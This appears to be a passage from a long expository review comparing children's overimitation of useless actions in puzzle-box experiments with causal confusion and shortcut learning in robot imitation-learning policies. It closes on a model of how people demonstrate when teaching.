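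A robot that stops exploring a machine after its owner's demonstration saves effort if she knows the machine and had time to show everything. If she was in a hurry, or had never found a second function herself, the robot will wrongly conclude that it has seen everything, and it will stay wrong because it has stopped exploring. Even an expert teacher can't demonstrate what nobody has discovered yet. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that teachers let children explore before a lesson, and a robot's designers could let it explore before a demonstration. The robot could also ask its owner whether she has shown it everything, which would settle the matter more easily than guessing from her silence.

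A learner can infer something from an omission only if a teacher chose the examples. Shoba Kirubakaran packed aprons because it was her job, so if she never packs a shirt in her recording, the robot can't conclude that it shouldn't pack shirts, only that she didn't pack any during that shift.

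## Why children copy unnecessary actions

Demonstrators do things that the task doesn't need, and children often copy these actions. Psychologists call this overimitation if the child could see that the action made no difference to the outcome. For example, a child overimitates by tapping a clear jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, because an adult did. Pressing every button that an adult pressed on a closed machine doesn't count, because any of the buttons might do something. In *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies published between 2005 and 2018, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues point out that the term means doing more than the goal requires, not more than the adult did.

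### The transparent box

The research began with *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), which used two plastic boxes of the same design, one opaque and one transparent. Each box had a hole in the top blocked by a bolt and a hole in the front covered by a small door. A reward lay in a tube behind the front hole. A barrier inside the box kept anything pushed through the top hole from reaching the tube.

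A human demonstrator hit the bolt with a stick, removed the bolt and pushed the stick into the top hole. She then opened the door and used the stick to pull the reward out through the front. When the box was transparent, observers could see the stick hit the barrier.

Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six from a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four watched this and then tried it themselves. Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the transparent one. The table shows the median percentage of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

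| Learners | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless top-hole action when the box was opaque and they couldn't see what the action did, but mostly dropped it when they could. The children kept it either way. The chimpanzees had to learn from another species, which might make them worse at copying in general, but that would not explain why they copied the useless action with the opaque box. Two further tests showed that they understood the physics well enough. They usually chose a rake that could touch the food over one that couldn't, and food in an open box over food behind a clear barrier.

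Horner and Whiten tried to stop the children from copying just to please someone. In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her, so in the main study she told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room. The children copied her anyway, and most put the bolt and door back in place before calling her in.

### Copying after training and warnings

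Before the test in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) used familiar containers to teach 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. For example, the experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur. He then asked which of these actions had been necessary, praised correct answers and corrected wrong ones.

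He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, again including a useless action, such as removing a bolt that held nothing in place. He told the child to get the turtle out in any way they liked, and left the room. Another 62 children had the same training but did not see him open the objects, and few of them used the useless parts.

The children who had watched him had odds of using those parts that were 147 times as high for one object, 22 times as high for another and 5 times as high for a third. Children who had done best in the training copied as much as the rest.

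Lyons and colleagues next pretended that the experiment was over. They gave each child a prize, and then the experimenter, who seemed to be in a hurry, asked for help checking whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Children copied the unnecessary actions less on one object, though these actions were still four times as common as among children who had never watched. Copying did not change significantly for the other two objects.

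They also warned 29 new children that the experimenter might do something silly, like the feather, and told them to do only what was necessary. The warning made no significant difference either. But each child saw only one of two objects, so the groups were too small to rule out a moderate drop in copying.

The researchers concluded that children automatically treat every deliberate action on an unfamiliar object as part of how the object works. This is usually a sensible way to learn, because people use many objects with hidden workings. But when an adult deliberately does something useless, the child forms a false belief about the object. A child who believes that the bolt matters will remove it even when trying to be efficient.

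Their best evidence comes from an experiment with an object in two halves. The experimenter performed the useless action on one half and the useful action on the other. For some children the halves were joined by a connector, and for others they were separated by a gap. Children copied the useless action more often when the halves were joined (p = 0.04). When there was a gap, they didn't perform it reliably more often than children who had never watched the experimenter. Even young infants expect that one object can't move another without touching it, so a child could hardly believe that the useless action affected the other half across the gap. If copying were only a social game, the gap should not have mattered.

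Other results are hard to explain as false beliefs about causes. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study in which many five-year-olds said they would perform a useless action but didn't know why, although they could explain the useful one. In another study, children about the same age as those in the 2007 experiments switched to the efficient method once the experimenter declared the session over.

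In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects, which left little to misunderstand. The children still copied useless actions, and older children copied more than younger ones. According to Hoehl and colleagues, those who copied were more likely to call the action silly afterwards. If false beliefs were the whole cause, copying should become less common with age, as children learn more about how things work.

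### Weighing the evidence for each action

A child could also treat an adult's actions as evidence about causes without assuming that all of them are necessary. Buchsbaum and colleagues tested this with 81 preschoolers and a toy that seemed to play music after certain actions, such as knocking, rolling or squishing. Their experiment shows how children decide which actions matter when the only evidence is which sequences succeed. It doesn't test overimitation in the strict sense, because nobody could see how the toy worked.

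The experimenter said that she had never played with the toy and didn't know how to make it go. She then tried five sequences of three actions. Each child saw one of three patterns, in which letters stand for actions:

| Pattern | Music followed | No music followed |
|---|---|---|
| All three actions seem necessary | ABC, three times | DEC, EDC |
| The last two seem sufficient | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC |
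| The last one seems sufficient | ABC, ADC, DBC, AEC, EBC | – |

No child saw the demonstrator perform only BC or only C, so a child who automatically treated all her actions as necessary would copy three actions whatever the pattern.

In a second experiment, an experimenter told 27 other children that she knew the toy and would show them how it worked, then demonstrated the middle pattern. The next table shows how many of the 27 children in each row made each choice.

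| What the child saw | Three successful actions | BC alone | C alone | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three seem necessary, naive adult | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Last two seem sufficient, naive adult | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Last one seems sufficient, naive adult | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Last two seem sufficient, teacher | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Children who learned from the naive adult adjusted what they copied to fit the evidence. Some picked out a shorter sequence that they had never seen on its own, but none of the children who learned from the teacher did.

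The researchers' model explains why children were divided over the middle pattern. In the model, adults are unlikely to waste actions, so longer sequences are more likely to be causes. With the settings that best fitted the children's choices, the probability of being a cause before any evidence is 0.31 for a three-action sequence, 0.10 for a two-action sequence and 0.03 for a single action.

In the middle pattern, the failures rule out everything except BC, ABC, DBC and EBC. Either BC is the only cause, or the three longer sequences are separate causes, or some mixture is true. The model multiplies the chances that each candidate is or isn't a cause:

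BC only: 0.10 × 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.033

ABC, DBC and EBC, but not BC: 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.90 = 0.027

The two explanations are almost equally probable, so it is reasonable for some children to copy two actions and others three. When the demonstrator is a teacher, it is more likely that all three actions are needed, because a teacher who knew that two were enough would probably have shown only those two.

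Children copied more with the teacher than with the naive adult, but the difference was modest. Fourteen children copied three actions with the teacher, compared with 10 with the naive adult, and nearly half of those who had a teacher did something else. The researchers also took the naive group from their first experiment and did not assign children at random to one adult or the other.

Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that earlier studies could have disagreed about overimitation because the adults in them differed in how knowledgeable they seemed. But children also overimitate adults who aren't teaching them. In an experiment by Hoehl and colleagues, five-year-olds copied useless actions about as often from a stranger who never spoke to or looked at them as from a friendly adult who addressed them directly.

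Communication mattered more when a second adult showed the children a shorter way to get the reward. Children who had learned the long method from a friendly adult kept using it if the second adult ignored them, but dropped it if the second adult addressed them. The children were alone with the box each time and could open it however they liked. Those who kept the long method had just seen the short one succeed, so careful reasoning about causes can't easily explain why they persisted.

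### A rule about how the thing is done

*Why do children overimitate?* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2013) suggests that children may know that an action has no effect and still see it as a necessary part of the activity. The paper compares this to football, where a player could get the ball into the goal more easily by hand but would no longer be playing football. If children see the action this way, they should expect other people to perform it too.

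The researchers tested 95 children aged three and five with three games. In one, the experimenter turned a clock hand on a separate box, then released a marble that rolled down a ramp and rang a bell. For some children, she first rang the bell without turning the clock hand, then announced that she was going to "dax" and performed both actions. For the others, she performed both actions and said only that she was going to ring the bells. Each child then had a turn. Next, a puppet rang the bell once after turning the clock hand and once without turning it, and the child had another turn.

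All the children copied the useless action in at least one game before they saw the puppet play, and all but one did so afterwards. When the puppet left the action out, children protested in 29% of turns, and about half the children protested at least once. They hardly ever protested when the puppet included it. In most of the protests, children used words such as "must". They protested more when the experimenter had called the game "daxing". Some protested even after the bell had rung, when they could no longer have been worried that the puppet would fail.

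A false belief about causes does not explain these protests well, because a child who thinks the clock hand rings the bell should change her mind when the bell rings without it. A wish to please the experimenter does not explain them well either, since wanting to be like the experimenter gives a child no obvious reason to care what a puppet does.

Other results fit the theory less well. If a sense of rules drives copying, calling the game "daxing" should have made children copy more, but it didn't. Copying may already have been too common to increase. Children also copied less after watching the puppet, as they would if some of them had wrongly thought the action helped cause the result. In most turns when the puppet left out the action, children made no clear protest, so the experiment can't show that every child who copied the action saw it as a rule.

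In the bell game, children copied the action on the clock hand even though it was on a separate box, but the children Lyons and colleagues tested did not copy across a gap. Hoehl and colleagues think the social situation explains the difference. The children in the gap experiment were alone and had learned that useless actions were silly. In the bell game, the experimenter had given no such training and was in the room, though she had turned away.

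### Wanting to be like the demonstrator

Children might also copy useless actions to get on with the person who performed them. In a 2011 study by Nielsen and Blank, four- and five-year-olds watched two adults open the same box, one with useless actions and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the box to the child. Children tended to copy the useless actions if the adult who performed them stayed, and to leave them out if that adult left. They saw the same two demonstrations in both cases, so a false belief about the box can't explain the difference.

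In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) tested whether people overimitate when they have little reason to please anyone. They disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, a researcher posing as another visitor opened the box using both useful and useless actions. Most children and most adults who watched then performed all the useless actions, although nobody had asked them to copy and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

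Studies of autistic children also give mixed support to the idea that children overimitate to affiliate with others. If they do, children who are less drawn to social contact might overimitate less. Hoehl and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which autistic preschoolers copied fewer useless actions than other children and showed less interest in the demonstrator's face when she performed them. But two earlier studies found no difference in copying, perhaps because they used different samples and procedures.

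Children may copy for different reasons at different stages. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) mention a proposal that learners first copy everything, assuming it is somehow relevant, and refine what they do later. Consistent with this, *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied helpful and unhelpful people equally at first, and preferred to copy the helpful ones only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

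### When children copy and when they stop

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all 54 studies, and that overimitation is flexible and usually useful. In their view, how much a child copies depends on how far the situation makes the child focus on getting the result efficiently and how strongly the child wants to do as the demonstrator does.

A child who sees the efficient method first is likely to focus on the result. In a 2018 study by Schleihauf and colleagues, five-year-olds who had seen only the useful action never performed the useless ones. When another adult then added useless actions, a few children adopted some of them, but overall the group performed them no more than children who had seen no demonstration. Children who have explored a box alone are also less likely to copy useless actions.

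The wish to comply is stronger when the demonstrator stays in the room or describes the action as a custom, and weaker when copying would do harm. In a 2016 study by Keupp and others, children copied a useless action less when doing so would make the experimenter lose something valuable. Compliance could also explain why children in a 2011 study by Lyons and others kept using a slow method in a race against an orangutan puppet, despite repeatedly losing. The researchers saw this as further evidence that the children had false beliefs about causes, but the children may have thought the extra steps were rules of the race that the puppet was breaking.

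An explanation with two adjustable influences can fit almost any result after the fact, so its predictions are a better test. Hoehl and colleagues predicted that children would rarely copy someone they disliked, whatever the situation. But children in a later study at first copied helpful and unhelpful people equally, which does not fit the prediction unless the children did not dislike the unhelpful people. The prediction seems to hold only once children know of an alternative.

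### Age, society and species

Overimitation is rare in very young children. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, say it appears between 18 months and three years. With a transparent box like Horner and Whiten's, 23-month-olds copied almost none of the useless actions. Copying rose by about 45 percentage points by preschool age and more slowly after that, and adults copied nearly everything. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that this is odd, because adults have less reason than children to copy actions that seem to do nothing.

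Familiar tasks can reverse the trend. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study in which an adult added useless actions to everyday routines such as making a sandwich, and five-year-olds copied fewer of them than three-year-olds did. When the researchers helped the children plan the task, copying almost disappeared at both ages. The younger children had probably lost track of which step led to what, so copying that looks like respect for a custom may sometimes be a failure to organise a long sequence.

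Children also take account of how many people do something. According to Rizvanović and colleagues, children aged three to six copied more faithfully when two people performed an action side by side at the same time than when one person performed it twice or two people took turns. People who act in unison may seem to be following a convention. But working together on one task doesn't have the same effect. Rizvanović and colleagues tested 101 children, who copied a useless action about as often when two people had to coordinate to perform it as when one person performed it alone. The researchers had expected the children to copy the coordinated action more.

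Researchers have found overimitation in every society they have studied, but not always among the children. Berl and Hewlett (2015) found almost none among four- to seven-year-olds of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, although Aka adults copied as much as Western adults. Ngandu children of the same age copied much more.

Children in Vanuatu and the United States both copied often when an adult presented an action as a custom. When the adult presented it as a way to get something done, children in Vanuatu copied more than American children. Parents in Vanuatu were more likely than American parents to see conformity as intelligent and as good behaviour, which might explain the difference. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that boys copied useless actions more than girls across the cultures it compared.

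Researchers have not found overimitation in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans, but dogs do something similar. *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver* (Mackie and Huber, 2024) cites studies in which 49% and 59% of dogs copied a useless action. Mackie and Huber asked whether dogs do this because they misunderstand what the action achieves.

The task used a ball in a lidded bucket and two open boxes on the floor. The dog's owner crouched on all fours, stepped into one of the boxes, pushed the lid off the bucket with their nose, showed the dog the ball and stepped into the box again. Of the 81 dogs, 25 had already learned that opening the bucket gave them the ball and that stepping into a box did nothing. Another 28 had only walked past the objects, and the other 28 were a control group that saw no demonstration.

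Dogs that knew from experience what each action did still went to the useless box about as often as dogs that didn't, but they usually got the ball first, while the other dogs usually went to the box first. Mackie and Huber conclude that the experienced dogs copied for a social reason, separate from getting the ball. In earlier work, dogs copied their owners more than strangers, which supports this conclusion. Mackie and Huber's finding doesn't show that dogs see rules in what people do, since no dog had the chance to object when someone else skipped the box.

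### What puzzle boxes leave out

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which a stranger shows a child how to get a prize out of a box. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) argue in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* that these design choices affect the results and limit what researchers can conclude about how children learn customs.

Many customs, unlike puzzle boxes, have no visible goal. Marin and colleagues give the example of Nahua children who help to prepare bread for the Day of the Dead. The purpose of the baking is to welcome the spirits of ancestors, and nobody can see whether that has worked. A child who learns such a custom can't sort its steps into useful and useless ones the way an experimenter can with a puzzle box.

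Researchers also usually record only whether a child performed an action. A child who taps a box once gets the same score as one who taps it three times, as the adult did, and many studies ignore the order of the actions. But someone learning a prayer may have to get the number and order of its parts right, so a high score for overimitation doesn't show that children copy accurately enough to preserve a ritual. Lyons and colleagues looked more closely than most. In their study, the adult used an awkward handle to perform one useless action, and 78% of the children who copied the action switched to an easier way of doing it.

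The prize is another complication, because children may copy everything if they want the sticker and think they have to earn it. Researchers don't always say whether children can keep what they find. Instructions also vary, from "do it however you want" to "just give it a try", and few researchers report what children asked during the test or how the experimenter replied.

The choice of tools can also affect how much children copy. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* notes that studies with high rates of copying have often used one tool for both the useful and useless actions, which might make the useless ones seem functional. Horner and Whiten used a stick in this way. Children copied the useless action less in another study that used separate tools, in which an adult circled a bottle with a string, which did nothing,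 and then hooked out the reward with a pipe cleaner.

These criticisms make it unwise to compare percentages across studies or to treat any one percentage as the rate at which children copy useless actions in daily life. They are less of a problem for comparisons within one study, such as Nielsen and Blank's, where every child saw the same actions on the same box and only the adult who stayed differed.

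### Reading a useless action in a demonstration

A demonstrator may want to keep an action even if it doesn't affect the visible outcome. For example, someone who lays the table in a particular order may care about the order itself. An engineer who removes every such action from a set of demonstrations assumes that people care only about the visible outcome.

Suppose a robot has watched its owner wipe her hands and then open a jar. It assigns a probability of 0.1 that wiping helps to open the jar, 0.3 that she wiped for hygiene or custom, and 0.6 that she just had sticky fingers. The robot loses 1 point for the time it takes to clean its gripper and 10 points for leaving out a step that matters, so it should copy the step whenever the probability that the step matters is above 0.1. The step matters in the first two cases, which have a combined probability of 0.4, so the robot should copy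 it even though it is probably pointless.

The robot could test the step by opening a jar without it. If the jar opens, the first explanation is wrong, but the probability that wiping matters falls only from 0.4 to 0.33. Similarly, the children who protested at the puppet had heard the bell ring without the clock hand, but they could not learn the rules of the game from that.

People's reactions are better evidence of whether a step matters to them. Suppose the owner objects half the time when the robot skips a step she cares about, and never when it skips one she doesn't care about. If the robot skips the wipe while she is watching and she says nothing, the probability that the wipe matters to her falls from 0.33 to 0.2. It falls to 0.11 after a second silence and to 0.06 after a third, which is low enough to drop the step.

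A robot could learn more quickly from how its teacher describes the task. "I'll show you how we make sandwiches" suggests that the method matters, while "I'll get this jar open" suggests that only the result does.

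## What machines copy that they should not

A robot trained by behavioural cloning can't evaluate the reasons for a step, so it may reproduce movements that served no purpose. It may also link a useful action to the wrong feature of the scene, a fault engineers call causal confusion.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates causal confusion with a policy that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes because a pedestrian steps out, but the light predicts braking so well that the policy can learn to brake when the light is on. When that policy drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a policy that waits for the light won't brake. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives well.

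Training would not reveal the fault, because the rule "brake if the light is on" would almost always match what the driver did. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, and the light turns on and off one image late. The rule would match the driver in 598 of the 600 images each minute, or 99.7%. It would be wrong only in the first image of braking, when the light is still off, and the first image afterwards, when the light is still on.

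Engineers usually check a policy on recordings they kept out of training, but the rule would match those recordings 99.7% of the time too, because a human was also driving in them. A policy that looked for pedestrians might do worse on this check, since pedestrians are harder to spot than a light, but it would brake when it needed to.

De Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information can make a cloned policy worse. In the video game Pong, they trained one policy on the ordinary screen and another on a screen that also showed the player's previous action as a number in the corner. The previous action predicts the next one well because players tend to keep moving the same way. The policy trained with the number predicted the expert's moves better on unseen recordings but scored lower when it played.

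De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in a realistic video game. It compared a policy that received only the current view with one that also received the car's recent path.

| Measure | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
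| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the demonstrator better but did worse on all three driving measures. The collision counts varied widely, so their exact ratio means little. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later gave the name "copycat problem" to the special case in which a policy relies on its previous action.

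As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed testing which features matter by having the policy act. They trained one network to work with any subset of its input features. With ten features there are 1,024 subsets, and one of them leaves out only the brake light. They then ran the policy in the game with different subsets and kept the one that earned the highest scores. In Pong, this policy did about as well as a comparable one trained without the number. But the method needs a score, or an expert who can answer questions, because the recordings alone can't show which features matter.

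Learning a reward instead of copying actions doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which systems learned rewards from people's preferences between pairs of movements. The learned rewards still depended on the wrong features, even after many comparisons. Examples that people chose as instructive made learning more efficient but did not prevent this error.

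### Familiar places and lookalike objects

Newer robot policies start from networks that already recognise many objects, so they might avoid such mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* with six vision-language-action models in LIBERO, a simulated tabletop environment. They swapped the requested object with another, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed.

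Five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been during training, even though a different object was now there. The sixth, π0.5 (a successor to π0), usually did the same but reached the right object in 42 of 200 attempts.

The researchers then examined how an instruction influences actions inside π0.5. It can help the network find the named object in the image, which then guides the arm, or it can affect the choice of action directly. They blocked each of these routes in turn and counted only attempts in which the arm could not have reached the object by going to some other familiar place.

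| Route from instruction to action | Attempts that reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Both open | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The model could therefore use the object's real position, but a learned link between the instruction and the old position usually overrode it. When every object was in its usual place, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 attempts, even with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot in that case, so a test that leaves objects where they were in training can't reveal the fault.

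Zhang and colleagues used this finding to correct the model without retraining it. At each step, they strengthened the influence of the route through the image and subtracted the influence of the direct route. In a broader test with moved objects, the share of attempts that reached the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%. The share that completed the task rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, so the robot still failed in most attempts.

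Objects that resemble the target can also mislead a policy. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a widely used cloning method, Action Chunking with Transformers, on 100 simulated demonstrations of each of two tasks. Both tasks involved moving an object to a container, but only one also varied the container's position. The demonstrations contained no lookalikes, so they did not show which of the target's features mattered.

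The policies succeeded in 98.5% and 99.7% of attempts when the table was clear. When the researchers added other objects and containers, some of which matched the target in colour or shape, success fell to 39.5% with the fixed container and 14.0% with the movable one.

The robot had learned the movements for picking up and placing objects, but it often applied them to the wrong object. With three objects of the target's colour on the table, it picked up the right one only 39.2% of the time. Once it had done so, it lifted and placed it almost as reliably as before.

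Chavan and colleagues then pasted artificial distractors into the training images while leaving the demonstrated actions unchanged, so the colour of an object no longer predicted where the arm should go. Success with distractors rose to 100% with the fixed container and 64% with the movable one. A version that also received a cropped picture of the target reached 94.5% and 88.5% in the same two settings. On a real robot arm with distractors, that version succeeded in 25 of 40 attempts, while the original policy failed in all 40.

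A policy can also come to depend on irrelevant objects being present. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to pass a red cube from one robot arm to the other while six other cubes lay on the table. Its performance dropped sharply when they removed the six cubes, although fewer objects should have made the task easier.

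### Losing track of the task

A longer task gives a policy more chances to conclude from a misleading cue that a step is already done. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot packs a fast-food order. In training, there were always two burgers on the table at the start, and the demonstrator always packed one before the fries, so a single burger on the table always meant it was time for the fries. When the researchers started the task with only one burger, the models skipped it and packed the fries.

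In another version, the researchers trained three models on two orders, burger then fries and burger then drink. They then asked for fries followed by a drink, which needed no new movements.

| Model | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% |

The models tended to reach for a burger first, as in every demonstration. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each is based on about 20 attempts. The differences between models may therefore be due to chance, but the drop on the new order is too large and consistent to be explained that way.

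The same researchers trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations with a real arm. Asked to put all the fruit in a basket, it packed a lemon and then a mangosteen, as in the demonstrations. When there was no mangosteen, it packed the lemon and then grasped at the empty spot where the mangosteen would have been.

### Disregarding the instruction

If a scene nearly always appears with the same task, a policy can do well without using the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the picture was usually enough to identify the task.

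In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 carried out the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the scene's old task in 60.9%. A correction that strengthened the instruction's influence raised the rate for the new task to only 21.7%.

A policy that follows instructions at the start of a task may ignore them once the task is under way. In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked π0 and π0.5 to fetch one of two identical bowls, then changed the request to the other. The models followed the change in all 80 attempts when it came at the very start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 control steps later, even though the gripper was still at least 20 steps from closing on the bowl.

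Li and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning can't detect this fault. Each demonstration has one instruction from start to finish. Once the arm is clearly heading for the left-hand bowl, its position identifies the task, and the instruction no longer helps predict the next action. A policy that ignores the instruction from then on has the same training loss as one that still uses it. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind would not change this.

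Moving the arm back to its starting position after the instruction changed raised success to 83.8% for π0 and 90.0% for π0.5. A version of π0.5 redesigned to make more use of the instruction, and trained on examples in which the instruction changes partway through, reached 92.1% without moving the arm back.

The way developers assemble their data makes such faults likely. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces them to large datasets made up of smaller ones that have little variety and differ greatly from one another. If one laboratory films only drawers and another films only cups, a robot trained on both can identify the task by the background alone.

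In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed a model some tasks only from the left and others only from the right, then swapped the camera angles. The model never completed the task it was given, and often did a task it had been shown from that camera angle instead. A training method that taught the model to predict how a task would unfold regardless of viewpoint raised the success rate to 58%.

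### Which failure resembles overimitation

These robots erred differently from the children in the puzzle-box studies, who added useless actions to useful ones. The driving policy leaves out a necessary action because it has linked braking to the wrong cue. The same is true of the robot that skips the burger or reaches for the wrong bowl.

Overimitation in children is less like causal confusion in cloned policies than the word "causal" makes it seem. According to Lyons and colleagues, a child who overimitates is wrong about what causes the outcome, whereas causal confusion is an error about what caused the demonstrator to act. The driving policy could have this fault even with perfect information about how brakes work.

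A closer parallel is a policy that copies a demonstrator's unnecessary movements. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes four policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations, of which none, 20%, 50% or 80% contained added pauses and detours. In those demonstrations, the wrist travelled 33% further on average than in the clean ones and moved much less smoothly. On a real robot, the policies smoothed out some of the roughness but kept most of the unnecessary path.

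As in overimitation, the learner does something useless because the demonstrator did it. But only the behaviour is similar, for three reasons.

Children often copy a useless action even when they can see that it isn't needed. A cloned policy doesn't represent whether an action is needed, because its loss doesn't depend on whether the task would have succeeded without that action. A system that infers goals by planning, like the one built by Zandonati and colleagues, could at least compare the demonstrated actions with a more direct way to reach the goal.

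Children also seem to copy at a different level from the policies. In the study by Lyons and colleagues, most of the children who copied the awkward action kept the step but changed the movement. The policies kept the shape of the movement, including parts that were probably never steps, such as a demonstrator's hesitation on the way to a cup.

Finally, children copy more or less depending on who is watching and how the adult describes the task, and some object when a puppet leaves out the extra action. A cloned policy could vary its behaviour this way only if its training data linked those circumstances to different actions. Even then, it would have learned when people perform the extra action, but not to treat leaving it out as breaking a rule.

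The arm that grasped at the missing mangosteen is an intermediate case. Its action was visibly pointless, but unlike the actions that children overimitate, it had been useful in every demonstration. The behavior of π0.5 in the study with moved objects also partly resembles overimitation, because the model had information about the right position and usually acted against it. But it performed a necessary action in the wrong place and did not add an unnecessary one.

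### What a fair test would need

Researchers could test whether a robot overimitates by adapting the children's experiments. Suppose a robot watches someone tap a clear jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy. It then gets an identical jar. Counting its taps would not be enough, because the robot might tap for several other reasons.

The robot must be able to tell that tapping the jar does nothing. A person can see this when the jar is clear, but the researchers would have to check that the robot can too. They could test whether it predicts that the lid will stay on after a tap, or whether it opens similar jars efficiently on its own. They should also include an opaque container, where copying the tap would be reasonable because the workings are hidden. If the robot taps both containers equally often, it may not be using what it sees.

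The experiment also needs a baseline without the demonstration, as in the studies with children. This is harder to arrange for a machine, because a policy cloned only from these demonstrations could not open the jar without them, so comparing it with an untrained policy would be meaningless. The researchers should start with a robot that can already open jars and show the demonstration with the feather to some copies of it but not to others. A third group of copies could watch the same person open the jar without tapping it, which would separate the effect of the tap from the effect of seeing any demonstration.

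The robot must be able to skip the tap. If every recording it learned from begins with a tap, an untapped jar is unfamiliar, and a cloned policy may be unable to continue from there. The robot would then tap for the same reason that the models in the fast-food task reached for a burger. Some of its training should therefore start with the jar untapped and the hand already on the lid.

A test should vary the demonstrator's apparent purpose while keeping the movements the same. The person might brush the jar with the feather by accident while reaching for the lid, say "I'll get this toy out", or say "This is how we open jars". A robot that taps equally often in all three cases is copying the movement regardless of its purpose. One that taps mainly after the third would be closer to a child. The wording and the jars should be new to the robot, because otherwise it might have learned that certain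 phrases go with certain movements.

The researchers would also need to check whether irrelevant cues trigger the tap. They could move the feather, change the tablecloth and put other objects nearby, then score the tap separately from success in opening the jar. If the robot taps only when the feather is where it was in the demonstration, it has the same fault as the driving policy.

Even a robot that passed all these checks might not treat the tap as a rule. To test that, the researchers could have it watch a second robot open the jar without tapping, and give it a way to object. If it does treat the tap as a rule, it should object more often after "This is how we open jars" than after the accident, even though the second robot opened the jar.

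## How people demonstrate when they mean to teach

Someone who says "This is how we open jars" will probably also open the jar differently from someone who just wants jam. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a person cooking a chicken for dinner washes her hands after touching the raw meat. If a beginner is watching, she may make sure the beginner sees her do it. Acting to get a task done is called doing, and acting so that an observer learns the task is called showing.

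### A model of showing

In 2016 Ho and colleagues extended the equations for choosing examples to whole sequences of actions. Their model first calculates how likely someone who is only doing the task would be to take each path, given a reward function R. It uses the same rule for noisy choice as inverse reinforcement learning. Bayes' rule then gives P_observing(R | path), which is how strongly an observer who assumes doing would believe in R after watching that path. A teacher prefers paths that make this belief strong:

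P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_observing(R | path)^α

As before, α sets how strongly the teacher favours helpful choices.

Suppose a grid is three squares wide and two high. A woman starts in the middle of the bottom row. Goal X is in the top left corner and goal Y is in the top right. She can reach X by going left and then up, or up and then left. The routes are equally short, so if she only wants to reach X, she has no reason to prefer either. But going up is also a sensible first step toward Y, and going left is not.

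Suppose also that the observer thinks X and Y equally likely, and expects people to take a wrong step one time in ten and otherwise to choose evenly between equally good steps. If she goes left first, the observer should put the probability of X at 0.82. If she goes up first, it stays at 0.5. Once she arrives at X, the probability is 0.98 if she took the left-hand route and 0.90 if she took the other.

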